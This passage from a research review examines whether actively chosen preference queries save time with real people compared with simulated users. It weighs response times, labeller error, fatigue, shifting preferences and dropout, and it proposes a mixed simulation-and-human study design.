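| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needs 59% fewer questions than picking but takes about as long. Choosing difficult comparisons can also reduce the number of questions without saving time. *ResponseRank* (2025) reviews evidence that people take longer to decide when they are close to indifferent, and some acquisition functions favour these pairs. It uses the delay as evidence that the two options are nearly equal. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reports that using response times made learning from image comparisons significantly more efficient. A simulator without response times leaves out both the extra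 time people spend on difficult comparisons and the information their delays provide.

The interface can matter as much as the choice of question. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts gave 86.7% more preferences in the same time when they could compare groups of behaviours instead of pairs.

Choosing informative questions can save little if people find those questions harder to answer. Suppose a chosen question carries 0.53 bits when people answer it with 90% reliability, and a random question carries half as much, about 0.27 bits. Choosing questions then halves the number needed. But if people are only 80% reliable on the chosen questions, each carries at most 0.28 bits, and almost all of the saving disappears. At 75% reliability, each carries at most 0.19 bits, and random questions are better.

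Studies with simulated errors disagree about how much wrong answers reduce the benefit of choosing which questions to ask. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) found that choosing uncertain items did worse than random choice when hard items attracted more wrong labels and the system assigned labellers at random. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, compared the two methods on three datasets (tumours, banknotes and particle signals). Choosing uncertain items did better on average on all three, even with 30% of labels wrong. Errors concentrated on hard items reduced this advantage more than evenly spread errors did, but only on the tumour data. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), noisier simulated users had to answer more questions, but choosing the questions reduced the number needed by a larger proportion.

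Actively chosen questions need not be hard for people to answer. Bıyık and colleagues' participants found information-gain questions easier than volume-removal ones, and the 25 people who tested *CRED* reported less mental effort than with two other methods. But Zhou and Biyik found no benefit from choosing questions when crowd workers answered them. People may also answer a question they can't judge. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that a forced answer from an unsure person may express no preference, and Rahtz and colleagues' labellers gave unreadable clips the same score as harmless ones.

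**Fatigue.** *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in batches. In the later batches, they gave the same label several times in a row more often and agreed with one another less. Because of this, choosing questions well could reduce the number of answers needed by more with real people than in simulation. Suppose people are 90% reliable for their first 100 answers and 75% reliable after that. A system that needs 100 chosen questions would still need 100, but one that needed 200 random questions in simulation would need about 380. If the chosen questions are more tiring, though, reliability falls sooner and the advantage shrinks.

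Tired people may also make errors that lean in one direction, for instance by always picking the shorter reply. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes checks for this kind of bias but does not measure its effect. Simulators can include fatigue. In *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025), simulated annotators get more tired as they label more.

Real people can change their minds. Suppose the cleaning robot's user says they would wait 50 seconds to keep the rug clean, and the robot rules out every limit below 50. After a week of waiting, the user's limit drops to 30. A robot that keeps halving the range will search only between 50 and 100, so it can't find the new limit. A robot that asks about random waiting times will sometimes ask about 35 seconds and can notice the change if it gives old answers less weight. Broad preferences may be fairly stable, since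 92% of Kirk and colleagues' participants agreed that their statement from two years earlier still described what they wanted from AI. But this is weak evidence about narrower preferences such as a waiting time.

If users have a 2% chance of quitting at each question, 67% of them will finish 20 questions and 45% will finish 40. A method that halves the number of questions therefore keeps more people. But if its questions are slow or annoying enough to raise the chance of quitting to 4% at each question, only 44% will finish the 20, and the method loses its advantage.

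Quitting can also distort the results. Of the 64 people who finished Gröner and Chiou's study, the researchers excluded 18 for working too fast and 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged. The group with the slowest system lost the most people. Those who remained may have cared less about the task, which could explain why they seemed to need fewer edits as the study went on.

### Combining simulated and real users

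The best argument for simulated users is that they allow experiments that are impossible with people. Uy ran 12,800 trials with at least 100 labels each. At 8.3 cents a label, human answers would have cost over $100,000. Even with that money, people would remember questions they had already answered, while a simulated user can start afresh with each method. No one can set the error rate of a group of people, but Uy could give both methods exactly the same wrong labels, and move the errors from hard items to random ones while keeping their number about the same.

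Simulations are useful for finding out why a method works and when it should fail. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* uses them for controlled comparisons. It also includes a user study, to look for effects that its rule-based simulator misses, and a case study on planning radiotherapy for cervical cancer. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

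For a test of query efficiency, a mixed design could work like this:

1. A small group of people answers easy and hard questions, some of them twice. The researchers record response times, changed answers and the points at which people quit.
2. The researchers build these patterns into several simulated users and test every method on all of them. They drop any method whose saving depends on one simulator.
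3. New participants use either the best remaining method or random questions, with chance deciding which. The researchers compare total minutes, the number of people who quit, and how satisfied people are with the result.

Testing with real people need not be expensive. In Gröner and Chiou's study, people took 28 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes. If times vary as much in a new test, about 123 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 25% saving in time. Two groups of that size would cost about $1,500 at the $6 per person that Gröner and Chiou paid. Detecting a 50% saving would take only about 31 people per group.
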